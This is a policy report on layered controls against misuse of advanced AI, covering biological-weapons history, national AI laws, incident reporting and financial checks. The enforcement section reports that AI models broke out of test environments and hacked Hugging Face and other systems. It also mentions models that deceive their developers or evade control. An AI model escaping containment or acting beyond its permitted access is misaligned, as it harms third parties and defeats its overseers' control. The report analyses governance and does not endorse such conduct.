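# Overlapping controls on the misuse of advanced AI: law, money, professional codes, transfer restrictions and supplier checks

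## What are overlapping controls, and where does the idea come from?

Overlapping controls on the misuse of advanced AI are separate measures that governments, banks, professional societies and companies each run for their own reasons, and that together make it harder to do serious harm with the technology. Misuse here means a person or group deliberately using an AI system to cause serious harm, which excludes accidents and AI systems acting on their own. Each measure is a layer, run by one kind of body, that can stop, detect or deter misuse at some point along the way, but no layer is reliable alone. Specialists in biological weapons faced the same difficulty decades earlier and came to call their answer a web of prevention, in which many partial measures together can do what no single treaty or rule can.

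### The acquisition chain

Before doing harm, a misuser has to obtain several things, in a sequence called the acquisition chain. The first is access to a model. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, mostly run on machines that their makers control, and customers reach them through an account. Some companies instead publish the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can download one of these open-weight models and run it without its maker. The next is computing power. Account holders need little of their own because the AI company supplies it, but running or retraining a large open-weight model takes a lot. The misuser then needs money or credentials (a payment card, a company address, a university affiliation) and the skill to ask for the right things and act on the answers. Some kinds of harm also require physical materials, such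 as chemicals, laboratory equipment or synthetic DNA. Suppliers are the businesses that provide these things, from AI and cloud companies to chip sellers and makers of DNA.

AI can enter such a chain in two ways. It may be the thing acquired, as when a group that plans to do harm by running a model steals the model's weights or buys restricted chips through a front company. Or it may help someone acquire something else, such as a pathogen or access to a hospital's computer network. In the first case, only the controls on AI can stop the group, whereas someone who uses AI to help obtain a pathogen must still get past every older control on pathogens.

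Biology offers the clearest case for overlapping controls. Steph Batalis (2024), in *Anticipating Biological Risk*, a policy study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the route to a biological weapon into a planning phase and a physical phase. Planning runs from the first idea through gathering information to an optional step of biological design. The physical phase runs from buying materials through production to release. AI models help with planning, but a misuser can manage without them because much of the same information is in journals and on public websites. A safeguard on a model therefore blocks only one of several routes, whereas a check on materials can catch people who never used a model. Materials checks have gaps too, because, as Batalis points out, used laboratory equipment, including benchtop machines for making DNA, turns up on auction sites.

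There is some experimental evidence that AI helps with the planning. Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) reports controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring a biological weapon when they had a frontier model to work with. Trials of this kind don't test the physical phase, but a better acquisition plan is, in part, a plan for getting past the other layers. At least one AI company treats that as a danger in its own right. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that xAI lists five critical steps at which it restricts help with biological and chemical weapons, and one of them is getting around supply-chain controls on restricted supplies and equipment. The layers are therefore less separate than they appear. When several fail at once for one shared reason,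 engineers call it a common-cause failure.

Breaking into a computer network involves far fewer steps, with no reagents to buy and no shipment for customs to inspect. Any protection has to come from the model's supplier, the network's owner or, after the break-in, the law.

### Five kinds of control

The layers fall into five kinds, according to who runs them.

| Control | Who runs it | Links it touches | What it mainly does |
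| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National law | Legislatures, regulators, police and courts | Potentially every link, often after the event | Deters; stops where it makes a licence a condition |
| Financial controls | Banks, payment companies and their supervisors | Money | Detects; stops when a bank refuses or freezes a payment |
| Professional codes | Scientific and engineering societies, universities, employers | Skill | Deters; prompts colleagues to notice and report |
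| Transfer restrictions | Export-licensing offices and customs services | Computing power, physical materials, some software and knowledge | Stops; detects through licence applications |
| Supplier checks | AI and cloud companies, chip sellers, makers of synthetic DNA | Model access, computing power, physical materials | Stops and detects |

A transfer restriction is a rule, usually an export control, that requires permission before goods, software, knowledge or remote access pass to certain people or places. The officials who grant permission consider the end use (what the item will finally be for) and the end user (who will finally have it). Most such rules developed around physical shipments. An intangible transfer passes software, data, knowledge or remote access without a physical shipment, so customs officers have nothing to inspect.

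Supplier checks adapt the know-your-customer check from banking, which is the duty or practice of establishing who a customer is and whether their activity fits their stated purpose. Batalis breaks it into three questions: whether the person is who they claim to be, whether they have the right credentials for the resource, and whether they have a valid need for it. Documents can partly establish identity and credentials, but need calls for judgement, and the supplier may have to judge an unknown start-up or a researcher who changed institutions last month.

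Money seldom appears in surveys of controls on dangerous technology. The longest inventory among the works this section draws on comes from Elisa Harris, in *Concluding Observations*, the closing chapter of a comparative study from 2016, and none of its 27 kinds of measure is a check on payments. Yet a misuser who buys anything has to pay for it, and the historians of the web of prevention count those who finance dual-use work among the people any such structure has to bring in. (Dual use is the property of serving both beneficial and harmful purposes.)

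The five kinds of control also differ in force. A statute binds everyone in a territory, a professional code binds members who care about their membership, and a supplier's check may rest only on company policy, as is common in AI. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review, found that most risk-management initiatives "remain voluntary", though a few jurisdictions are starting to turn some of them into legal duties, according to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

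### From deterrence to prevention

In 1993 Graham Pearson directed the Chemical and Biological Defence Establishment at Porton Down, the British government's laboratory for defence against such weapons. Feakes, Rappert and McLeish (2007), in *A Web of Prevention?*, tell how he brought the "web of deterrence" into the debate that year. His premise was that "no arms-control regime is guaranteed to be wholly effective", so that governments had to surround arms control with other measures. He named four elements:

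- comprehensive, verifiable and global arms control for chemical and biological weapons;
- broad monitoring and control of exports;
- effective defensive and protective measures;
- determined national and international responses to anyone who acquired or used the weapons.

Pearson may have taken the phrase from nuclear strategy, where similar wording was already in use. Writers on NATO had used "seamless web of deterrence" to describe the alliance's policy of answering any attack at a matching level. Pearson's idea assumed the same kind of opponent, one who weighs the likely gains and losses before acting, which in the early 1990s meant a state. Export controls make a weapons programme slower and more expensive, vaccines and masks reduce what an attack would achieve, and the threat of a response makes attacking riskier. A government weighing all this would see less to gain from starting a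 programme.

By 2001 Pearson, now at the University of Bradford, was writing of a "web of reassurance" instead. Regional wars had replaced the confrontation of East and West, and the public wanted protection from rogue states and non-state actors (people, groups or companies that do not act under the authority of a state). The list still had four elements, but national and international controls on the handling, storage, use and transfer of dangerous pathogens had replaced export controls. Export controls do not cover a person who buys or steals a culture in their own country, but domestic rules can. In 2004 UN Security Council Resolution 1540 obliged every state to have such rules.

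The name that stuck, "web of prevention", came from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which launched an initiative on biotechnology and weapons in 2002, aimed more at life scientists than at governments. A year later, it complained that everyone who could help attended to a single part of the problem, whether the treaty, laboratory safety, disease surveillance or counter-terrorism. "Seldom is synergy of action achieved between the different entities concerned", it wrote, and it asked for a web of prevention to connect them. *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (Novossiolova, Whitby and colleagues, 2019), which Pearson co-wrote, later extended the web to natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks. This makes practical sense because the same clinics and laboratories respond to all three. It also makes the idea harder to test,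 because the more the web covers, the less clear it is what would count as its failure.

A diplomatic collapse, which came after Pearson's second web and before the Red Cross's, did much to make the idea popular. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the weapons but has no inspectorate. From the mid-1990s, a group of its member states negotiated an addition that would have set up declarations and inspections under an international organisation, on the model of the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2001 the United States rejected both the chairman's text and the whole approach, which it called "not a workable structure for biological weapons". Several other governments also disliked the text, but less openly. Harris adds that American biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies had opposed on-site inspection. As Feakes and colleagues recount, the negotiation had taken up almost all international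 effort on biological weapons for most of a decade, and few people inside any government could see the whole range of measures.

Governments failed to agree on inspections in 2001, so the inspections were never tried, and the episode does not prove that one agreement cannot handle a problem like this. Verifiable arms control was also the first item on Pearson's 1993 list, as part of the web rather than a rival to it. The structure that spread after 2001 was Pearson's web without that first part. It spread through codes of conduct, export lists and meetings that admitted scientific and professional bodies for the first time, and some of its appeal came from the lack of an alternative.

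Harris judges that the many measures of the past half-century, taken together, have helped to prevent hostile uses of nuclear and biological technology. She may well be right, but it is hard to say whether the web has worked, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

Some people thought the whole idea was a mistake. In June 2006 Martin Rees, then president of the Royal Society, warned in the *Guardian* that millions of people would soon have access to biological and computing expertise, and that a single person could cause widespread disruption. He asked scientists to forgo some experiments. Ross Anderson, professor of security engineering at Cambridge, replied that the "worldwide surveillance and regulation" he saw in the proposal was "foolish and wicked". According to Feakes and colleagues, he argued that natural diseases such as HIV, SARS and influenza kill millions,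 while laboratory weapons do not. If Western universities refused to train Sudanese pathologists, he said, Khartoum would lack a capable public health service when the next virus came down the Nile, and everyone would be less safe. He thought scientists should pursue knowledge and accept that it would occasionally cause harm.

Feakes and colleagues answer that a web "is not intended to block out all light". That is fair, but his main point still holds. A control can destroy more protection than it gives, and the people who lose by it are often not the people who designed it. The strength of this objection depends on the control. It is strong against a rule that excludes students by nationality, but much weaker against a DNA company asking a customer what an order is for, since an honest customer still gets the DNA.

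### The same idea in AI

Writers on AI have adopted this structure and call it defence in depth. In August 2026 the research organisation RAND published nine measures against AI-assisted biological attacks. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) sorts them by purpose: managing access to dangerous information, disrupting access to materials, looking for signs of misuse, and deterring attacks. RAND's lead author, Steph Guerra, told Axios that the threat calls for a "layered system of mutually reinforcing approaches", which is very close to what Pearson wrote in 1993. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies the same thinking to AI chips, the security of the computers that hold models, and safeguards on the models, because complete assurance for any one of them may be out of reach. The layers are meant to buy time while societies toughen their infrastructure and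 stockpile protective equipment, which is a more modest aim than the word "nonproliferation" suggests.

The phrase defence in depth also has a narrower meaning, which is easy to confuse with the broader one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers adopting it as layers of safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring afterwards, all of which a single company may run. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from an association of AI companies, distinguishes technical safeguards on a developer's systems from societal safeguards beyond them. Three filters inside one company share a budget, a management and a commercial motive, unlike a filter, a bank's alert and a customs licence. Pearson argued for a web of this second kind, and we can learn little about it from evidence that a company's filters back one another up.

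### When such a structure can work

Layers need something to hold on to. If a misuser must pass through a link that few people control, and those people can tell a bad customer from a good one, even a modest check there does a lot of work. If the link is everywhere, ten checks may do little. The late Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in chemical and biological arms control, tried to make this judgement systematic in *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security* (2012). He and his contributors rated emerging technologies as high, medium or low on their risk of misuse, and then separately on how governable they were. For the second rating he used five tests:

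- the maturity of the technology;
- the number of scientific disciplines that come together in it, which National Academies' *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018) lists as convergence;
- whether it consists more of hardware or of intangible information;
- its rate of advance;
- how far it has spread internationally.

For most of these, it is easy to see which answer makes control easier. Inspectors can count machines but not copies of a file, a rule lasts longer if the technology it covers changes slowly, and ten countries can agree more readily than a hundred. The effect of maturity is less clear. Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2026), in *Creative Uses of IT*, recall the dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980: a young technology is easy to change but nobody knows what needs changing, and by the time the need is clear, change has become slow and expensive. A mature technology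 is also more useful to someone who wants to misuse it. In *Double-Edged DNA*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Tucker gave maturity as one reason why gene synthesis had caused more concern than other biotechnologies.

Tucker's team rated 14 technologies for risk and governability. Only one, the chemical microprocessing device, rated high on both. This device is hardware, a miniature reactor for making chemicals. Five others, including the synthesis of viral genomes, had a mix of high and medium ratings.

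Michael Moodie, a former assistant director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, reviewed the book in the Arms Control Association's *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*. He admired the case studies but doubted that a different group of experts would have given the same ratings. His main criticism was that Tucker insisted throughout that each technology needs a tailored package of binding laws, voluntary standards and informal practices, but the book has "virtually no discussion of or guidance for" choosing the measures or fitting them together. The nearest it comes is the remark that formal regulation is more likely to be worthwhile where a technology is more governable, which is true but, as Moodie says, gives policymakers little help. He also noted that people who intend misuse will tend to work where there are no controls, so a package designed for one well-run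 country may not reach them at all.

The acquisition chain partly answers Moodie's criticism, though nobody designed it to do so. Batalis in effect goes through the chain step by step, asking which measure applies and to whom, and this exposes steps that have no measure at all. She finds that most oversight of biological research in the United States depends on federal funding, so privately funded work escapes it. The chain cannot show how much adding one layer to another helps, which is partly a matter of arithmetic and is discussed later.

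Harris's comparison illustrates Tucker's tests with real cases. She ranks nuclear technology as the most governable, followed by biology and then information technology, using an approach borrowed from the US National Academies. Nuclear technology began as a government weapons project. Only a few materials matter, chiefly highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, and when she wrote, 15 countries had plants to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel and fewer than ten supplied the technology. Biology began in civilian life, and its materials are spread across university, company and government laboratories in many countries. The Australia Group, a set of states that coordinate their export lists, controlled more than 125 pathogens and toxins and nine categories of equipment. Turning a pathogen into a working weapon remained much harder than people generally believe, which helps explain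 why biology does not rank closer to information technology. Information technology needs no special materials or facilities, and about fifteen billion devices were already online.

By a count of the entries in Harris's inventory, nuclear technology had 22 of her 27 kinds of measure (one of them only partial), biological technology had 25, and information technology had five. Harris does not remark that biology had more kinds of control than nuclear technology, though it was still harder to govern. Biology lacked international inspection, which governments had failed to agree on in 2001, and the number of controls is a poor guide to protection when the strongest one is missing.

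Her explanation for the five is partly political. She argues that governments accept limits on themselves when they see a large risk to human life, and by 2016 cyberattacks had shut down banks and wrecked centrifuges without killing anyone. On AI, Guerra told Axios in August 2026 that most of the dangerous thresholds in biology had not yet been crossed. If Harris is right, governments may well hold back from the more burdensome AI controls until one of them has been.

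### Scoring frontier AI

Tucker's book dealt with biology and chemistry and did not rate AI, so the scores below are this report's own. They use Tucker's three-level scale, on which "high" means easier to govern. Another assessor could reasonably place several of them one level higher or lower.

| Tucker's test | Frontier AI | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maturity | Medium | Companies sell working products that a rule can name, but uses and methods are still shifting |
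| Number of disciplines | Medium | Building a model takes chip-making, software, data and power supply together; using one takes none of them |
| Hardware or information | High for chips, low for weights | Chips come from a short list of producers; weights are a file |
| Rate of advance | Low | New models overtake the thresholds and lists that regulators write |
| Spread | Medium for closed models, low for open-weight ones | Few companies build at the frontier; anyone can hold a copy of published weights |

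The important split in the third row is between chips and software. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), American export controls on advanced chips, which began in October 2022, rely on the cooperation of Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, and on a few chokepoints such as the machines that print the finest circuits. In this respect they are almost like controls on nuclear technology. Controls on software have far less precedent. The nearest example *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives of multilateral export control of a category of software is the addition of intrusion software, in 2013, to the list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which states coordinate their export rules. Even good secrecy would win only a short delay, since the same paper supposes that outsiders would be perhaps several months behind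 if the leading laboratories kept their methods secret.

Alexander Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* examines AI and other digital technologies that might help a state acquire nuclear weapons. It grants that their digital form could make them spread more easily, but finds that government efforts, along with the properties of the technologies and their would-be users, tend to limit both the spread and its effects. This finding may not apply to cyberattacks, because a file might be all an attacker needs, which is never true of a nuclear programme.

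Frontier AI therefore has no single place on Harris's line. A closed model that customers reach through an account resembles gene synthesis, which Tucker described as the business of some 50 companies, mostly in the United States, Germany and China. In both cases, the seller can ask questions, keep records and refuse service. Once a model's weights are public, its place on the line is with information technology, and the company that made it can no longer check who uses it. The remaining controls on misuse are those on chips, if the model is large, and on payments and whatever materials the harm requires.

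## What do national laws forbid, require and punish?

National laws punish people who misuse AI, put duties on the companies that build and supply it, and give other controls legal force. A bank reports a suspicious payment because a statute requires it to, and a chip exporter applies for a licence because selling without one is a crime. The laws used to punish misuse are mostly ones that legislators wrote long before chatbots existed. Outside China, the duties on AI developers are less than two years old, and the authorities have barely begun to enforce them.

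### Old offences, new tool

For most crimes, the tool used makes no difference. Someone who breaks into a hospital's network commits the same offence whether they wrote the code or had a model write it. The section on criminals in the US executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, creates no new crime. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing existing laws, chiefly those on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud, against anyone who uses AI to break into or damage a computer. Weapons law works the same way. Under the US biological weapons statute, developing, acquiring or possessing a pathogen for use as a weapon is a crime wherever the instructions came from, with a sentence of up to life.

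Prosecution is harder earlier in the acquisition chain, while the misuser is still planning. To convict someone of an attempt, American federal prosecutors must show a "substantial step" towards the crime, and English prosecutors must show an act that is "more than merely preparatory". A person who has spent a month asking a model how to grow and dry bacteria has probably done neither, and a graduate student may have asked the same questions for a thesis. Conspiracy law covers planning, but it requires an agreement between people, so it does not apply to someone acting alone with a model. Often the first act a prosecutor can use is an order for equipment or a culture, which is one reason checks on materials matter so much.

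Some countries criminalise earlier steps towards terrorism than towards other crimes. In Britain, any conduct in preparation for a terrorist act is an offence if the person intends to commit one or help someone else do so. It is also an offence to collect information likely to be useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse, and prosecutors need not prove a terrorist purpose. Saving such information from a chatbot would presumably count. As a result, journalists and people who are merely curious may have to explain themselves to a court. American law is narrower. Teaching someone to make a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction is a federal crime only if the teacher intends a violent crime to follow or knows that the pupil intends to commit one.

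AI may change the evidence available in misuse cases more than it changes the law. People tell chatbots what they want and why, so a supplier's logs can contain a statement of purpose, which library records did not. Someone who misuses an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no such record with a supplier, so investigators have to seize the computer.

### Offences aimed at the tool

Britain has gone further for child sexual abuse images. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", meaning a thing made or adapted for creating such images. The maximum sentence is five years. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information or a service, which is broad enough to cover model weights. Prosecutors do not have to show that the defendant produced any images, and a defendant who claims they had no cause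 to suspect what the file was must prove it. In August 2026 the official text still marked these sections as not yet in force.

On a plain reading, the phrase "made or adapted" excludes a general image model that somebody could abuse but covers a copy that somebody has retrained on abuse images. The distinction matters because, according to a UK government factsheet, the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that traces such material, found a widely shared guide in 2023 to producing it with one mainstream model. The Act exempts internet services that unknowingly store a generator for a user, provided they promptly remove it or block access once they know, which gives hosts a strong legal reason to act on reports.

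The same Act bans "nudification" apps, which use AI to undress people in photographs, according to UKTN (2026). The EU instead uses a product rule, the AI Act, which since 2 December 2026 has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Breaking the EU rule leads to an administrative fine, whereas the British offence carries a prison sentence.

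These are easy cases, because nobody has a lawful use for an abuse-image generator. Hacking tools are harder, because security testers need the same software as criminals. Britain's Computer Misuse Act therefore makes supplying them a crime only if the supplier intends criminal use or believes it is likely, so prosecutors again face the problem of proving intent. A model adapted for biology would raise the same problem.

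### What developers must do

The main rules on developers differ in whom they cover and in what a breach costs.

| Rules | Who is covered | Duty that bears on misuse | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act; enforceable against model providers since 2 August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 training operations | Assess and reduce risks such as weapons help and cyberattack; report serious incidents; secure the model | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
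| California, SB 53; in force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act; in force from 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California, but report within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation |
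| US Executive Order 14409; signed 2 June 2026 | Developers who volunteer, if their model passes a classified test of cyber capability | None; they may give the government up to 30 days' early access | None |
| China, Interim Measures on generative AI; in force since August 2023 | Providers of services to the public in mainland China, with no computing threshold | Stop illegal output; restrict users who break the law and report them | Warnings, correction orders and suspension; fines under other statutes |

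Computing power is a crude proxy for danger, but a developer can measure it before release. The EU's threshold, 10^25 operations according to ComplianceHub, is a tenth of the American one. In California, which developers above the compute threshold have heavier duties depends on their revenue, according to McGuireWoods' *California's First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). A small company with a very capable model therefore has lighter duties. Illinois has passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

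The fines differ far more than the duties. A company with yearly revenue of $10 billion could owe up to $300 million under the European formula (Wilson Sonsini, 2026), but at most $1 million per violation in California. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators cut California's maximum from $10 million while the bill was in progress. New York later made the same cut for a first violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. At that level, bad publicity probably deters a large developer more than the fine does.

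The American state laws work mainly by turning a company's own promises into duties. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the state attorney general can sue if it does not. A developer that promises in its framework to refuse help with evading supply-chain controls, as xAI does in its policy, would be legally bound to keep that promise. But it could weaken the promise if it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

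The definitions leave out a good deal of misuse. New York and California, in nearly the same words, define a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If a gang supervises a model as it attacks a power company, the attack seems to fall outside the last category. The EU's list of risks includes cyber offence without this condition on oversight.

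None of the Western rules requires a licence to release a model. New York comes closest, because a large developer must file a disclosure statement to operate there, but the statement covers ownership and contacts, not model safety. China requires more before launch. Services that could sway public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. These requirements serve censorship as well as safety. China still has no general AI statute, although the State Council first put one in its legislative plan in 2023.

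### The voluntary preview

Executive Order 14409, the June order published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), expressly rules out mandatory licensing. It instructs agencies to design a framework through which developers can show the government a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify based only on their cyber capability, so a model that was dangerous in biology but ordinary at hacking would not qualify.

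Lawyers writing in Mondaq (2026) doubt that the arrangement is voluntary in practice. Anthropic gave the government an early look at two models, but the Commerce Department still put export controls on them on 12 June and didn't lift the controls until 30 June. Other developers will have noticed that the government can close a foreign market within hours. Knowing this may make them cooperate more than a statutory duty would, but they can't tell in advance what would satisfy officials, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat companies alike.

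### When may a company tell the police about a user?

In the United States, an AI company that sees a user planning violence is usually allowed to tell the police but rarely required to. The Stored Communications Act limits what communication and storage services can give the government without a warrant or other legal order, but it lets them disclose a user's messages when they believe in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires it. How far the Act covers conversations with a chatbot is unsettled, and most companies reserve a right to disclose them in their terms of service.

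Child abuse material is the main exception. A provider that learns of it must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, but the statute does not require anyone to search for it. There is a constitutional reason for this limit. If Congress required companies to search their users' messages, courts might treat the companies as government agents, and defendants could then challenge the evidence as the product of an unreasonable search.

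European law comes closer to requiring companies to report. The Digital Services Act obliges hosting services to inform the authorities promptly when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, but whether a chatbot is a hosting service is again open to argument. Data protection law allows a company to report a possible crime as a legitimate interest, provided it sends no more than it needs to. Forwarding every odd conversation would probably fail that test. In Britain, anyone who withholds information they believe could help prevent an act of terrorism commits an offence unless they have a reasonable excuse. China's rules go furthest, since providers must report users who use the service for illegal activity, which in China includes a great deal of political speech.

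The new incident-reporting laws do not fill the American gap. California gives companies 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Mayer Brown, 2025), and New York has copied this deadline. But most kinds of incident defined in these laws involve harm that has already happened, and the rest involve a model that deceives its own developer. A company that catches a user planning an attack and closes the account therefore has no incident to report. Its own policy determines whether it calls the police, and some companies have done so while others have not, as later cases show.

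### Protecting the people who report

Outsiders cannot see how a company handles the accounts it flags, so enforcement depends partly on employees reporting problems. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, and they can sue if the company retaliates, according to Steptoe. Legislators removed contractors from this protection, which leaves a sizeable gap if contractors do much of the testing and review. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so whistleblowers must rely on New York's general labour law.

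The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, runs a reporting tool for insiders. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a secure inbox where staff and contractors can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions. The AI Act also extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it. European employment law may not protect someone in San Francisco, so the option to report anonymously is useful to them.

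### Enforcement so far

No regulator appears to have fined a developer under any of the new frontier-AI laws. The EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, it asked about security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models once they are on the market, which is how a provider would notice misuse. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate a model itself, though according to European Commission guidance it prefers to begin with technical discussions. It may also lack the staff and money to do much more. A study by the organisation Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found its planned staff and budget inadequate.

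The cases that have gone furthest involve attacks by AI models that no person directed, rather than misuse. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed break-ins by its own models during testing. The Commission asked both companies for information in the autumn. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Act does not apply during testing but begins to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The companies may well contest this reading. Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*.

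California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes a case based on public nuisance and the state's law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. It does not mention SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI. SB 53's definitions may explain why the state used older, more general law. The attack caused no reported death or injury, so deception of the developer seems to be the only type of critical incident the state could argue.

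Much the same happened in Europe, in a case that did involve misuse by users. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened an investigation into X in January 2026 after manipulated sexual images made with its Grok tool appeared on the platform. The Commission used the Digital Services Act because its powers over model providers would not take effect for another seven months.

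### Binding or voluntary?

New York's legislators argued that binding rules were needed because, although the major developers already publish safety frameworks, not all of them disclose enough or in a consistent form. A voluntary system also cannot bind a developer that does not join. The opposing worry is that the technology will change faster than the law. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, accept that acting too early can entrench bad policy, while waiting leaves the public exposed. They defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence, with companies choosing their own safeguards and the state checking their claims.

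Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) reached a similar position in *From Principles to Rules* before any of these laws was in force. They recommended starting with binding but general principles under close supervision, then adding detailed rules as regulators learn. Their case assumes, among other things, that companies know best how to make models safe and that companies' incentives do not match the public interest. Someone who thinks the incentives do match will find voluntary commitments sufficient. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) would start with voluntary publication because one laboratory can do it alone, and they point out that banking supervision also began by agreement. They still want contracts and law to follow, so the banking precedent supports starting with voluntary rules but gives little support for relying on them alone.

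The federal government objects partly because states are making the rules. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws on AI development and said states should not penalise developers for a third party's unlawful use of their product, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). That principle directly concerns misuse, but it hardly affects SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which punish a developer for failing to publish, report or keep its commitments, not for a user's crime. Industry's complaint about conflicting state rules has more substance. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said on a panel that the burden falls hardest on smaller businesses (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). But the $500 million revenue threshold already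 exempts those businesses from most of the duties in the frontier laws.

Congress has not yet overridden any state's AI law. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). SB 53 already covers transparency and incident reporting but requires no audits. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, is now rewriting it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

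## Can controls on money stop misuse of AI?

Financial controls can hurt a business that profits from misuse of AI, and they leave records that help investigators afterwards. They rarely expose an individual misuser, because using a model costs very little and the payment looks like millions of innocent ones. Governments built these controls to find drug money and later extended them to terrorism and weapons. Some researchers now want to apply the same method to sales of computing power.

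### How a bank might notice a weapons buyer

Suppose a trading company wants to buy a machine tool for another country's missile programme. When it opens an account, the bank must establish who it is and who ultimately owns or controls it. Software compares its payments with those such a company would normally make, so a furniture importer that starts paying for precision machinery should stand out. If the bank's staff can't explain the payment, they file a suspicious activity report with the government and must not tell the customer. In the United States the report goes to a Treasury bureau, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). The bank also compares the names on payments with sanctions lists and must block the money if one matches.

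Only the list check reliably stops a payment, and it works only on names that a government already knows. The other steps are less suited to catching a weapons buyer, who hides where money is going and whose money may be lawful until it is spent, than a launderer, who hides where it came from. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, a review of the American system, make a similar point about terrorist financing, which became a central target of the system only after the attacks of September 2001.

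The international standards come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments founded in 1989. It evaluates how well countries follow its recommendations and names those that fail badly, and banks elsewhere then apply extra checks to customers from those countries. Its standards on proliferation financing (paying for the spread of weapons of mass destruction) require countries to freeze the assets of anyone the UN Security Council has listed over such weapons programmes. According to FATF (2025), only 16% of the countries assessed were highly or substantially effective at this. FATF also found that 69% of jurisdictions had major or structural deficiencies in investigating, prosecuting and convicting people for terrorist financing. A buyer can therefore often avoid a careful bank by using one in another country with weaker checks.

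### How well do bank controls work?

The harshest assessment of anti-money-laundering controls is Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020), which estimates that they affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and cost more than a hundred times what the authorities recover. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), Pol estimates that authorities recover about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that criminals generate each year, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance. *The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, gives a lower cost of over $200 billion in 2023, which would still far exceed the recoveries. Pol warned that the data were "poorly validated" and that his findings could not be definitive. Judge and Kashyap cite higher estimates of the share captured, 0.2%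 from a UN office and 1.1% from Europol, but even these are small.

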